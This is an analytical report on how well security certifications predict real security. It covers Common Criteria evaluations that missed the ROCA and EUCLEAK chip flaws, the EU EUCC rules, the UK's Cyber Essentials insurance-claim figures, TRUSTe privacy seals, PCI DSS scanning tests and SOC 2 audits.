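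Severity scores are also an imperfect measure, because they depend partly on how an attacker reaches the product. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) describes a flaw that lets a thief copy the secret keys in one of its login devices. The flaw's severity score was only 4.9 because the attack requires physical possession of the device and expert skills. If attacks on products certified at higher levels more often require physical access, those products will have lower average severity scores even if their code is no better.

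The correlations leave out smartcards, and with them most of the products that went through the strictest evaluations. According to *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), smartcards account for 32 percent of all Common Criteria certificates, and 97 percent of smartcard certificates are at level 4 or higher. The *sec-certs* researchers excluded them because the smartcard industry rarely reports flaws to the public database. They found only two distinct vulnerabilities for the whole category, on 23 certificates.

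The study also leaves out products that were never certified, so it compares stricter evaluation with lighter evaluation and cannot show how certified products compare with uncertified ones. The most common kinds of flaw in certified products, such as memory errors and failures to check input, were similar to those in open-source software. This suggests that certification does not eliminate any common kind of flaw, though certified products could still have fewer flaws overall.

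### ROCA

For security chips, the best evidence comes from two flaws in products of the German manufacturer Infineon. Researchers disclosed the first, known as ROCA, in 2017. People use RSA keys to sign documents, encrypt data and prove their identity. Each key has a public half and a private half, and calculating the private half from the public one should be practically impossible. An Infineon software library generated keys for which this calculation was feasible, though expensive.

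Svenda (2025), in *Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis*, estimates that breaking a key of a common length takes about 140 years of processor time, or under two months on a thousand processors. Svenda, one of the discoverers of ROCA, also estimates that it affected one to two billion chips. These included chips in the national identity cards of Austria, Estonia, Slovakia and Spain, and 25 to 30 percent of the world's trusted platform modules, the chips that protect encryption keys in computers.

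German certificates from 2012 covered chips with the faulty version of the library, so the flaw went unnoticed in certified products for at least five years. Nobody appears to have published how many evaluations missed it. The *sec-certs* program linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those 16, though some of the 119 products may not have used the faulty function.

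Smartcard makers often build on a chip that already has a certificate. They have to show that they use the chip as its documents require, but the laboratory does not evaluate the chip again. This saves money, but it also spreads flaws. Janovsky and colleagues found that 77 other certified products relied, directly or indirectly, on one chip with the ROCA flaw. They also found that chips with higher evaluation levels tended to have more products relying on them, so a flaw in a highly evaluated chip can do more damage than one in an ordinary product.

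Reusing a certified part can also create a flaw that neither the part's evaluation nor the finished product's is likely to find. Researchers traced the weakness in a different smartcard to a certified cryptographic library that offered a secure version and a fast version of the same functions. According to the library's security target, the fast version lacked certain protections. The card's developers had probably used the fast version by mistake.

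The certificates were of little help in tracing ROCA. In June 2017 an affected Austrian company sent the EU countries a warning that named two vulnerable products and a firm that had built on the chip, but not Infineon. The Estonian government did not realise from the warning that its identity cards were affected. It learned of the problem in early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could vote online with those cards. The Estonian cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty library, so only someone who knew that the library was the common factor could have made the connection.

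### EUCLEAK

The second Infineon flaw, EUCLEAK, became public in September 2024. Roche (2024) showed in *EUCLEAK* that someone who held an affected device for a few minutes could extract the secret key it uses to sign messages. The flaw affected security keys such as the YubiKey 5, which people plug into a computer to prove who they are when they log in. A thief could copy the secret key for one online account and return the device, and the owner might never notice. The thief would have to open the device and would need about €10,000 worth of equipment.

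Roche demonstrated the full attack on two products and found strong signs of the same weakness in two newer kinds of Infineon chip. He suspects that it affects every Infineon security chip that uses the company's own cryptographic library, and Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this. He did not test passports or cars. The danger to most users is small, and Roche's company, NinjaLab, advises people to keep using their security keys because the keys protect against stolen passwords, a much more common threat.

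Roche estimates that the chips and the flawed part of the library passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024. Trusted platform modules went through vulnerability analysis at AVA_VAN 4, and the other chips at AVA_VAN 5, the highest grade. Infineon also obtained almost 30 maintenance reports.

### Why so many evaluations missed the flaw

This weakness lay within what the laboratories had to examine, unlike the Hikvision camera's network connection. Security chips are supposed to protect their secrets even when an attacker is holding the chip. The certificates listed the library by version number, and laboratories have access to the source code, which Roche did not have.

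ROCA is harder to judge because the laboratories' detailed reports are confidential. The certificates named the faulty RSA library as an optional part of the chip, but outsiders cannot tell whether a laboratory tested the generated keys and overlooked the weakness or never ran a suitable test.

If each of the 80 evaluations had independently had a 10 percent chance of finding EUCLEAK, the probability that all of them missed it would have been about 0.02 percent. Either the chance of finding it was much lower, or the searches were not independent. They probably were not independent, because laboratories may reuse results from earlier evaluations, and the laboratory that evaluated a product usually does the later re-evaluations. The 80 certificates may therefore represent only a few thorough examinations of the flawed code.

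The flaw was also difficult to find. Roche worked on it intermittently for two years and at one point gave up. A laboratory with a fixed budget might reasonably have stopped earlier. ROCA and EUCLEAK show that the strictest evaluations can miss serious flaws for years. Laboratories do not publish the flaws that vendors correct during an evaluation, so we cannot tell from these cases how often evaluations succeed.

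### What happened to the certificates

ROCA did not lead to the discovery of EUCLEAK. In 2012, BSI certified one of the chips affected by ROCA. It recertified the chip in 2020 at an enhanced version of level 6, with the same version of the signing library in which Roche later demonstrated EUCLEAK.

Roche informed Infineon and the German and French certification bodies in April 2024, and Infineon had a working correction by July. But most chips already in use, including those in YubiKeys, cannot receive a new library. New YubiKeys have used Yubico's own library since May 2024, a change that the company said was already under way when it discussed the flaw with Roche. heise online's *EUCLEAK*, a German news report, describes three new certificates that BSI issued for Infineon trusted platform modules with corrected software. BSI also issued a new certificate with AVA_VAN 5 for a family of chips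 on Roche's list (BSI, 2026).

Customers had to find other ways to learn which products were affected. In heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, BSI said that manufacturers would inform their customers where necessary and that German identity documents did not use the vulnerable combination of chip and library. In January 2025, Gematik, the national digital health agency, withdrew its approval of the affected models of electronic cards used by German health professionals. heise online's *Digital Health* reports that the cards would be blocked in stages.

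Certification bodies sometimes rely on old evaluations after a new vulnerability is found. Janovsky and colleagues describe four certificates that were archived together after a vulnerability was discovered, and new certificates that were soon issued based on the old evaluations. They also found vendors that had reduced the scope of a certificate instead of fixing the flaw. This can be justified for parts that nobody can update, but the new certificate then covers less than the old one under much the same name.

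National bodies also differ in how strictly they enforce their own rules. The German and Dutch schemes require the oldest certificate on which a new product depends to be re-evaluated every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found apparent violations in 23 percent of German cases and 1 percent of Dutch ones, although some re-evaluations may not have been published.

### Vulnerabilities under the new EU scheme

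The European Union has its own Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, with detailed rules for vulnerabilities found after certification. The main rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The scheme has two assurance levels, "substantial" for AVA_VAN 1 and 2 and "high" for AVA_VAN 3 to 5. It does not allow self-declaration, and certificates normally last at most five years.

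A company with an EUCC certificate must watch for vulnerabilities in its product and analyse the effect of each one it learns about. If a vulnerability probably means the product no longer meets the terms of its certificate, the company must report it to the certification body. If the vulnerability is exploitable under the conditions the certificate covers and nobody can repair it, the body must withdraw the certificate. If a repair is possible, the company must propose one, and the body reviews the certificate. The body can also suspend a certificate, and the company must then tell its customers.

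Some of these rules address the problems that ROCA exposed. A chip maker must warn companies whose own certificates depend on its chip. National authorities must share information about vulnerabilities with each other, and can ask certification bodies to check whether other certified products have the same flaw. Under these rules, Estonia would have had a better chance of learning about the flaw in its identity cards in time.

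The conflict between repairs and certificates remains. The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), lists the repair of an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which requires a new evaluation. Products sold as certified must also be identical to the version that the laboratory evaluated. A vendor that releases an urgent repair may therefore still have to sell the repaired product without a certificate for a time.

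The amendment also requires the EU's cybersecurity agency to publish the security target for every certificate, so buyers can check what the evaluation covered. But vendors are the first to assess whether a flaw matters, and they send their analyses to the authorities, not the public. Companies must enter publicly known and repaired vulnerabilities in a public database when they lose a certificate. If they had to do so for every certificate, researchers would no longer need to match product names by computer.

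These rules mostly take effect after somebody has found a flaw, and outside researchers found ROCA and EUCLEAK. National authorities must also check a sample of at least 4 percent of certificates every year. At that minimum, a random sample would cover fewer than one in five certificates during a five-year lifetime. But authorities must select the sample according to risk, so chips that many other products depend on could receive more attention.

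## Cyber Essentials and cyber insurance claims

Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in June 2014, certifies organisations, whereas the EUCC and the Common Criteria certify products. It covers how organisations protect the computers and networks they use, whoever made the software. The government often says that certified organisations make 92 percent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Unlike the correlations for Common Criteria products, this figure compares certified organisations with uncertified ones.

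### Five controls and two levels

The scheme grew out of attacks on several large organisations. A forerunner of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, investigated them and found capable attackers using ordinary techniques. According to Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), an article by the NCSC's head of industry assurance, the investigators judged that one or more of five controls would have stopped the attacks:

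- Firewalls admit only the network traffic from the internet that the organisation needs.
- Secure configuration means that computers and network devices run only the services their role requires.
- User access control gives accounts only to authorised people, who can reach only what their work requires.
- Malware protection stops known malicious software and untrusted programs from running.
- Security update management means that staff install available fixes for known flaws.

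At the basic level, the organisation fills in an online questionnaire, a board member signs it off and a certification body reviews the answers. At the Plus level, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last one year. Since October 2014, suppliers have needed a certificate for central government contracts that involve personal information or certain IT services. According to Kehoe (2026, *Avoiding the auto-fail under cyber essentials' new rules*), the scheme's rules have since become stricter, and some shortcomings now mean automatic failure.

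*Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that certification bodies awarded 46,245 basic certificates in the year to June 2026, nearly three-quarters of them renewals, and 15,185 Plus certificates. Organisations must pass the basic level before they can get Plus, so about a third of certified organisations have had an independent test. *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), published by CyberSmart, which sells certification, reports that about 52 percent of large employers are certified, compared with 24 percent of medium-sized firms, 7.4 percent of small firms and 1.4 percent of firms with fewer than ten staff.

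### Where the 92 percent comes from

Anne W attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover* explains that a UK organisation with a turnover under £20 million qualifies for this insurance if its certificate covers the whole organisation. AIG underwrites the policy, which pays up to £25,000, and the broker Sutcliffe & Co administers it. The claims data therefore came from the insurance business, and neither company appears to have published the calculation.

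The government had quoted two lower figures before:

| First quoted | Claim | Comparison group | Period of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Certified small and medium-sized firms 60% less likely to need to claim | not stated | not stated |
| 2023 | 80% fewer claims | organisations with the same policy but no certificate | 2022 |
| 2024 | 92% fewer claims | organisations without a certificate | not stated |

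The first figure is from NCSC (2022). The second is from the NCSC's 2023 annual review, as quoted in the government's evaluation of the scheme. The third is in the *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) from IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the NCSC. None of the official statements of the 92 percent figure gives the number of policies or claims, or mentions any adjustment for size, sector or existing security.

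If the three figures measure the same thing, then in about two years certified firms went from making 40 claims for every 100 made by comparable uncertified firms to making 8. Yet Anne W writes that the basic set of controls has not changed since 2014. A fivefold change under the same controls suggests the result depends heavily on which firms and which year the insurer counted.

Officials have also described the figure in stronger terms than it supports. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister, Clark, said of whether the scheme improves security that "we can now prove that it does". The NCSC has written that organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place" make fewer claims. An insurer can easily see who holds a certificate, but many firms use the controls without one. In a 2023 government survey, 20 percent of businesses said they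 had all five controls, far more than were certified.

### Other reasons for fewer claims

Claims are an imperfect measure of attacks. An uncertified firm with the same policy presumably bought it, since it cannot have received it free with a certificate. A firm that buys cyber insurance knows it is insured and may have bought the policy because it expected trouble. A firm that got £25,000 of cover with its certificate may forget about it or have a larger policy elsewhere. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* states that firms cannot claim on two policies and can decline the free one.

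An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that firms seeking a certificate are already careful enough to have half as many incidents as other firms, and that holders of the free policy claim for only a quarter of the incidents that a paying customer would claim for. Certified firms would then make 87.5 percent fewer claims even if the scheme prevented no incidents. The scheme would have to prevent only about a third of the remaining incidents to bring the figure to 92 percent.

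Some biases could make the scheme look less effective than it is. Government suppliers that handle personal data may be more attractive targets, and certified firms may notice more of the attacks they suffer. Among small businesses, the certified ones also tend to be larger, with more staff and computers to attack. Certification schemes can also attract worse applicants, as some website privacy seals did. Nobody can tell which of these effects is largest without the insurer's data.

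Chance is less of a concern, because a reduction this large would be hard to explain by luck even if there were few claims. If 10,000 certified firms had made 8 claims and 1,000 uncertified firms had made 10, the reduction would be 92 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 80 to 97 percent. If the certified group consists of firms with the free insurance, the reported figure also applies only to firms small enough to qualify for it, and is weak evidence about large organisations.

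### The 2024 impact evaluation

The government commissioned a fuller study in July 2023. The researchers considered following organisations from before certification until at least a year afterwards, but chose the quicker option of comparing certificate holders with organisations that had never been certified. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) draws mainly on two surveys from late 2023, of 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 never-certified organisations, and on 33 interviews with holders.

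Certification bodies were supposed to forward the survey to their customers, but some may not have done so. Interviewers phoned 8,845 organisations for the other group, and 491 took part. The researchers weighted the answers by organisation size and nation but could not examine in detail how else the two groups differed. Among the certificate holders, 26 percent also used ISO 27001, the information security standard, compared with 11 percent of the others.

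Pye Tait did not compare how many attacks each group had suffered, because successful attacks may be rare and organisations are reluctant to disclose them. The results are therefore mostly opinions. Among certificate holders, 82 percent were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 91 percent said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected. But organisations without a certificate rated their understanding and confidence about as highly. Pye Tait suspected that the uncertified organisations were overconfident, but the certified ones could be just as overconfident.

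Pye Tait also asked certificate holders how far they would have put each control in place without the scheme. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average was 9.2 for firewalls, 9.1 for malware protection and 8.4 for each of the other three controls. If these answers are accurate, certification changed little. Pye Tait warned that respondents may have overestimated what they would have done, or may have been more security-conscious from the start.

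Some interviews suggest that certification made a difference. One large company said the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 machines nearing the end of their life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. The main reason for first seeking a certificate, given by 35 percent of holders, was that a government contract required it. These firms are useful for judging the scheme because they did not necessarily apply out of concern for security, but Pye Tait did not report incident rates for them or for anyone else.

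### The Lancaster University tests

*Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), a government-funded study from Lancaster University, assessed the five Cyber Essentials controls against 200 vulnerabilities drawn at random from the public CVE catalogue for 2013 and 2014. The researchers interviewed staff at four small and medium-sized firms, in finance, specialist scientific services, web development and hospitality, and modelled each firm's network. Two researchers then judged independently whether the controls would stop an attacker from exploiting each vulnerability with widely available tools. The team launched no real attacks because it did not want to disrupt the firms' work.

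| Effect of the five controls | All 200 vulnerabilities | The 137 that applied to at least one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 131 (65.5%) | 95 (69.3%) |
| Partly blocked | 61 (30.5%) | 40 (29.2%) |
| Not blocked | 8 (4.0%) | 2 (1.5%) |

Nearly all the partly blocked vulnerabilities left the firm exposed until the software's maker released a fix. The controls could not block a few others, which nobody could repair.

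The controls fully blocked 65.5 percent of the 200 vulnerabilities and at least partly blocked 96 percent. Pye Tait wrote that they mitigated 99 percent of the 200, but that figure comes from adding up the results for the four firms and includes partial protection. Pye Tait also wrote, correctly, that no vulnerability was mitigated without the controls. However, the researchers were comparing all five controls with none, and many uncertified firms have at least some of them.

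In *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), Such, Ciholas and colleagues note that their results depend on firms following the scheme's guidelines almost perfectly. For example, they assumed that firms install every fix correctly and on time, although studies of users show that this does not always happen. This assumption matters a great deal because installing fixes contributed to blocking more vulnerabilities than any other control. The study left open how well certified firms follow the guidelines.

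The tests also left out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks. Hinton (2026), in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses*, reports NCSC data showing that in 88 percent of incidents at large organisations, attackers got in by exploiting internet-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts or using remote access services. The Lancaster tests are most relevant to attacks on exposed applications. They provide little evidence about attackers who log in with stolen passwords, though access control should limit the damage.

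### What newer data add

According to Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in December 2025 that the government held no data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the previous 12 months, and cited the 92 percent figure as evidence that the controls work. Muncaster reports that 49 percent of 500 smaller UK firms had an incident in a year, and GRC Solutions' *How Cyber Essentials helps organisations avoid a £195,000 risk* quotes 82 percent for medium and large businesses. Neither figure is broken down by certification.

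The NCSC also cites a wealth manager that required more than 2,800 partner firms to obtain the Plus certificate and then had about 80 percent fewer incidents. IASME names St James's Place as a company with such a requirement. Because the firms had to take part, selection is a weaker explanation for this result than for the 92 percent figure. But the company may have improved its security in other ways at the same time, and there was no similar group of firms without the requirement to compare with.

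This evidence makes it likely that the controls prevent many simple attacks, because the Lancaster tests show how they would do so. The insurance figure suggests that certified small firms are better risks for an insurer, perhaps much better. The evidence that certification adds anything beyond the controls themselves is much weaker. Yearly renewal and the Plus tests give firms a reason to keep the controls working, but the only evidence of this effect comes from interviews and one company's experience with its partners.

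### A trial the government could run

A new subsidy offers a chance to test the link between Cyber Essentials certification and insurance claims. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026), a press release from the UK's digital ministry, announced in November a 75 percent discount on certification for smaller firms. The more than 230 companies that have signed a government pledge on cyber security can also refer groups of their suppliers for free certification, in some cases with a free adviser.

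The government could randomly choose which suppliers receive the free offer this year and which receive it a year later. Both groups would get the same insurance policy and answer the same questions about incidents. Researchers would compare all the suppliers offered it this year, including those that declined, with all those still waiting. Comparing only those that accepted could make the scheme look better than it is, because more careful firms might be more likely to accept. A third group could receive the adviser's help with the controls but no certificate, which would separate the effect of the controls from the effect of being certified.

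Suppose 2 percent of firms have a serious incident each year and certification halves that. If every firm accepted the offer and no firm in the other group got a certificate, the trial would need about 2,300 firms in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If only half accepted, it would need about 10,800 in each group. The trial would need many suppliers or several years of data.

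The insurer could provide better evidence sooner by publishing the number of policies and claims, broken down by turnover, sector, certificate level and whether the firm had paid for its cover. Researchers could then compare similar firms and check whether Plus holders claim less often than firms that only completed the questionnaire. They could also follow firms that kept the same insurance after their certificates lapsed.

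## Privacy seals, card-payment scans and audit reports bought by the audited

Holders of a Cyber Essentials certificate made far fewer insurance claims than uncertified firms, though certification may not be the reason. By contrast, one researcher found that websites displaying the best-known privacy seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it. The company behind that seal depended on fees from the sites it certified. Online shops likewise pay for the security scans they need to accept cards, and technology companies pay the accountants who report on their security controls.

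### Websites with and without the TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe, which began as a non-profit, let websites display its privacy seal for a fee of up to $7,999 a year. A site had to certify its own practices, disclose how it used personal information and accept complaints from users. Microsoft and eBay both displayed the seal. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed such schemes as an alternative to detailed regulation of online privacy.

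*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared lists of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's programs gave each web form a separate email address and counted the messages sent to it. They also installed software offered by the sites on virtual computers and scanned it for spyware. The sample was about half a million of the most popular sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. He made the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, a US network of local business organisations.

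| Edelman's comparison | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were 2.2 times as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.7 to 2.9). The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for a site's traffic and the ending of its address, such as .com or .org. TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways. When he looked only at sites with email forms or downloads, the association was about a third weaker but still statistically significant.

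However, SiteAdvisor did not measure what TRUSTe certified. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal, since TRUSTe did not limit the number. One certified site offering "free" gifts had a privacy policy that allowed it to share email addresses, and one test address received 485 different messages a week. The seal could be accurate about such a site's policy and still mislead visitors who took it as a general sign of honest business, as Edelman argued most users did.

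### How a lax seal attracts worse applicants

Edelman explained the result by adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the most eager to join a scheme because the other side cannot tell them from the rest. A seal does little for a famous shop but may help a dubious site a lot, because it reassures visitors who would otherwise leave. A light check lets the dubious site through as easily as any other.

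A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

If users noticed this, they would ignore the seal and sites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggested that many users learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and later members could profit from the reputation these had given the seal. If so, the quality of members should have fallen. In old membership lists, none of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 percent of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006.

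This trend is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because Edelman had only recent ratings to apply to past members. If a dishonest site had closed in the meantime, SiteAdvisor probably had no bad rating for it, so the early lists may have included more dishonest sites than the ratings show.

BBBOnLine checked applicants more strictly. They had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Three of its 287 members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected if they had been no better than other sites. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, so the data suggest that the seal was informative but do not establish it. The stricter check was also slow, and the bureau had issued only 631 of these seals and had a backlog of applicants. It later closed the scheme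 to new applicants.

### TRUSTe's reply and the FTC's case

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion of a draft that Edelman circulated that year. TRUSTe reported that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something before certification. It called SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred on the side of rating sites untrustworthy.

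TRUSTe also responded about four sites that Edelman had named. It said that two had left the programme and one was on its list because of a database error. The fourth was certified, and TRUSTe would require it to submit its software to a new scheme for downloads. Removing the first three from Edelman's count still leaves 5.1 percent of the certified sites untrustworthy. A TRUSTe employee commented that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had pointed them out. This supports Edelman's complaint that TRUSTe relied on outsiders to find violations.

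In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified company each year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and the Commission approved the final order in March 2015 (FTC (2015)).

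TRUSTe did not admit wrongdoing. Its chief executive said the missed reviews involved clients with multiyear contracts, and that TRUSTe had reviewed the vast majority of those clients every other year (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014).

The settlement does not confirm Edelman's result. His membership lists end in January 2006, around when the alleged failures began. The FTC's case was about false statements, and the agency did not allege that the unchecked sites had mistreated anyone. A seal company that honestly described its weak standards would not have broken the order's terms.

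### The card industry's standard

The PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits payment card data. Visa, Mastercard and other card brands formed the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it. Its 12 main requirements, with 79 more detailed items beneath them, cover matters such as network security, access to data and staff policies. A shop that does not comply can lose the bank account it uses to receive card payments.

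Banks can ask a shop for up to three kinds of evidence, depending on how many transactions it handles. The shop answers a questionnaire about itself, and a scanning company tests its website from the outside every quarter. An assessor also visits the largest shops, usually those with more than six million transactions a year. Most online shops are too small to need the visit, so their compliance rests on the questionnaire and the scan.

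The questionnaire depends heavily on the merchant's honesty. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) judged that a scanner could check the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the version for merchants that store card data. They found no direct legal penalty for answering falsely, although a card brand may fine a merchant if its non-compliance leads to a breach.

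### An online shop with 35 flaws

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scans by building a working online shop with 35 security flaws and ordering scans like ordinary customers. Scanners could detect 29 of the flaws from outside. The other six concerned stored data, such as passwords kept in readable form. The industry's guidelines required a shop to fix 26 of the 29 before it could pass.

The researchers used six scanning services, four of which the Council had approved. After each scan, they fixed only what the service told them to fix and ordered another, until the shop passed. The contracts did not allow them to name the services.

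| Price per year | Approved by the Council | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed | Of these, found but not required to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 | yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| $250 | yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| $2,995 | yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| $495 | yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| $236 | no | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| $804 | no | 7 | 25 | 4 |

All six services certified a shop with serious flaws. The $2,995 and $495 services had identical results because one used the other's scanning system, so the experiment tested only five scanners. The sample is small, but the cheapest and most expensive approved services performed about equally badly.

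None of the scanners detected that the shop sent sensitive information, such as login details, without encryption. They also missed two login forms vulnerable to SQL injection, a common flaw that lets an attacker send commands to the database. All six detected that the database was reachable from the internet, which should mean automatic failure, but four passed the shop anyway.

The researchers then wrote a scanner that would not disrupt live websites and used it in 2019 to check for 17 of the flaws on 1,203 sites that took card payments. At least one appeared on 94 percent of the sites, and 86 percent had a flaw serious enough that they should have failed.

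The 86 percent figure makes the danger look greater than it was. The most common flaw that sites were required to fix, found on 63 percent of them, was loading code from another website without checking that nobody had altered it. This can let a thief copy card numbers, but only if the thief first tampers with the other website's code. The researchers found a total of 334 flaws that they rated as high severity, so at most 28 percent of sites had at least one. Among these flaws, 169 sites accepted unencrypted connections and 112 had outdated remote-access software.

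Rahaman and colleagues could not confirm that the sites had passed a scan, but assumed that most had because banks require it. The experiment shows that a pass is poor evidence of compliance, but it cannot show whether shops that pass lose less card data, because it did not cover breaches or shops outside the scheme.

The researchers sent their results to the Council, and an experienced member replied. The Council passed the paper to the companies that run its approval tests, and explained that it regularly changes those tests to stop scanners from learning them. It also warns or removes approved scanners after customers complain. The member pointed out that some flaws are hard to test for without disturbing a live shop. The Council's tests leave out flaws with a severity score below 4 out of 10, but the scanners missed many with much higher scores, including SQL injection flaws that scored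 9.8.

### Compliant until the breach

A common defence of PCI DSS is that no breached company was fully compliant at the time of its breach. This can be true even though breached companies held valid compliance reports. According to Rahaman and colleagues, who mention the case only briefly, the US retailer Target had passed its assessment before it lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013. If an investigator had then found a violation, Target would have counted as non-compliant despite having passed.

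The defence is weak because the investigator assesses compliance after the breach, knowing where the attacker got in, and looks for the requirement that should have prevented it. With 12 broad requirements, one nearly always fits. Merchants that have not been breached keep their compliant status because nobody examines them as carefully.

Violations are also common among merchants in general. Suppose that 86 percent of all shops have a flaw they are required to fix, and that breaches happen at random, regardless of compliance. Ten breached shops would then all be non-compliant about 22 percent of the time. If a full inspection found a violation at 99 percent of shops, that figure would rise to about 90 percent.

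A fair test would give investigators a mix of breached and unbreached merchants without telling them which were which. If the breached merchants had clearly more violations, the requirements would predict breaches, but this would not show that the certificate does. A bank sees only the report on file, so it needs to know whether merchants with a valid report are breached less often than similar merchants without one.

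### ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports

Business customers often ask a software supplier for an ISO 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 report or both, and a supplier can lose a contract for not having one. ISO 27001 concerns how an organisation manages information security, and the organisation decides which parts of its business the certificate covers.

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's security controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls as of a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes, says that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. The auditor may list controls that failed, so a customer needs to read the report rather than just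 ask whether it exists.

It is hard to study whether either document predicts fewer breaches. Companies normally show their SOC 2 reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential, so researchers have no public list of holders to match against breach records. Suppliers that need a report also tend to hold data for many other companies, which makes them more attractive targets for attackers than firms whose customers never ask for one.

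### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT students left university to found Delve in 2023, a start-up that promised its software would prepare companies for these audits in days. In March 2026 the anonymous author DeepDelver, in *Delve* (2026), accused it of producing fake evidence and of writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. The author was a former client, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Y Combinator, a start-up programme that had backed Delve, later removed it from its directory, which Delve's co-founder described as parting ways.

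Delve denies the allegations. In *Response to Misleading Claims*, it says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports, and that customers may choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. It says the pre-filled policies and board minutes were templates for customers to complete, and that reports have similar wording because companies use the same standard controls. In a second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik alleges that the accuser bought the product under false pretences and stole company data.

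In the same statement, Delve admitted that it grew quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. It was removing auditing firms that did not meet its standards from its network, offering all active customers free repeat audits, and stopping any automation involved in the audits. These steps are consistent with serious problems at some auditors, but they do not establish fraud, and a company under this much pressure might take them even without such problems.

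Delve itself says customers could edit a draft report before the auditors tested their controls, so this detail does not depend on the anonymous author. Part of a SOC 2 report is the audited company's description of its own systems, so an early draft is not improper in itself. But the arrangement works only if the auditor is willing to contradict the draft.

A company's security may also be fine even if its audit report is worthless. Scape, which had used Delve, said in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls existed independently of Delve. That may well be true, but Scape's customers could no longer use its audit report to check.

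The accounting profession had reasons for concern beyond one company. The growing number of SOC 2 audits prompted guidance for the accountants who inspect other firms' work, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The accounting firm KPMG warns that auditors who partner with vendors of compliance software face threats to their independence, such as undue influence and self-interest.

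### Who pays and how good the test is

Part of the problem may be that assessors take money from the companies they assess. Edelman (2006) argued in a post on his website that a certifier is unlikely to set tough rules when it earns a fee for each seal it issues and nothing for a rejection. Rahaman and colleagues similarly argue that a strict scanner may lose customers who are tired of failing.

But TRUSTe and BBBOnLine both charged the sites they certified, up to $7,999 and $7,000 a year. If BBBOnLine's members really were better, payment alone cannot explain TRUSTe's result. The more obvious difference is that TRUSTe's checks relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves. The Better Business Bureau also had a long-standing reputation to lose, so its incentives may have differed even though the fees were similar.

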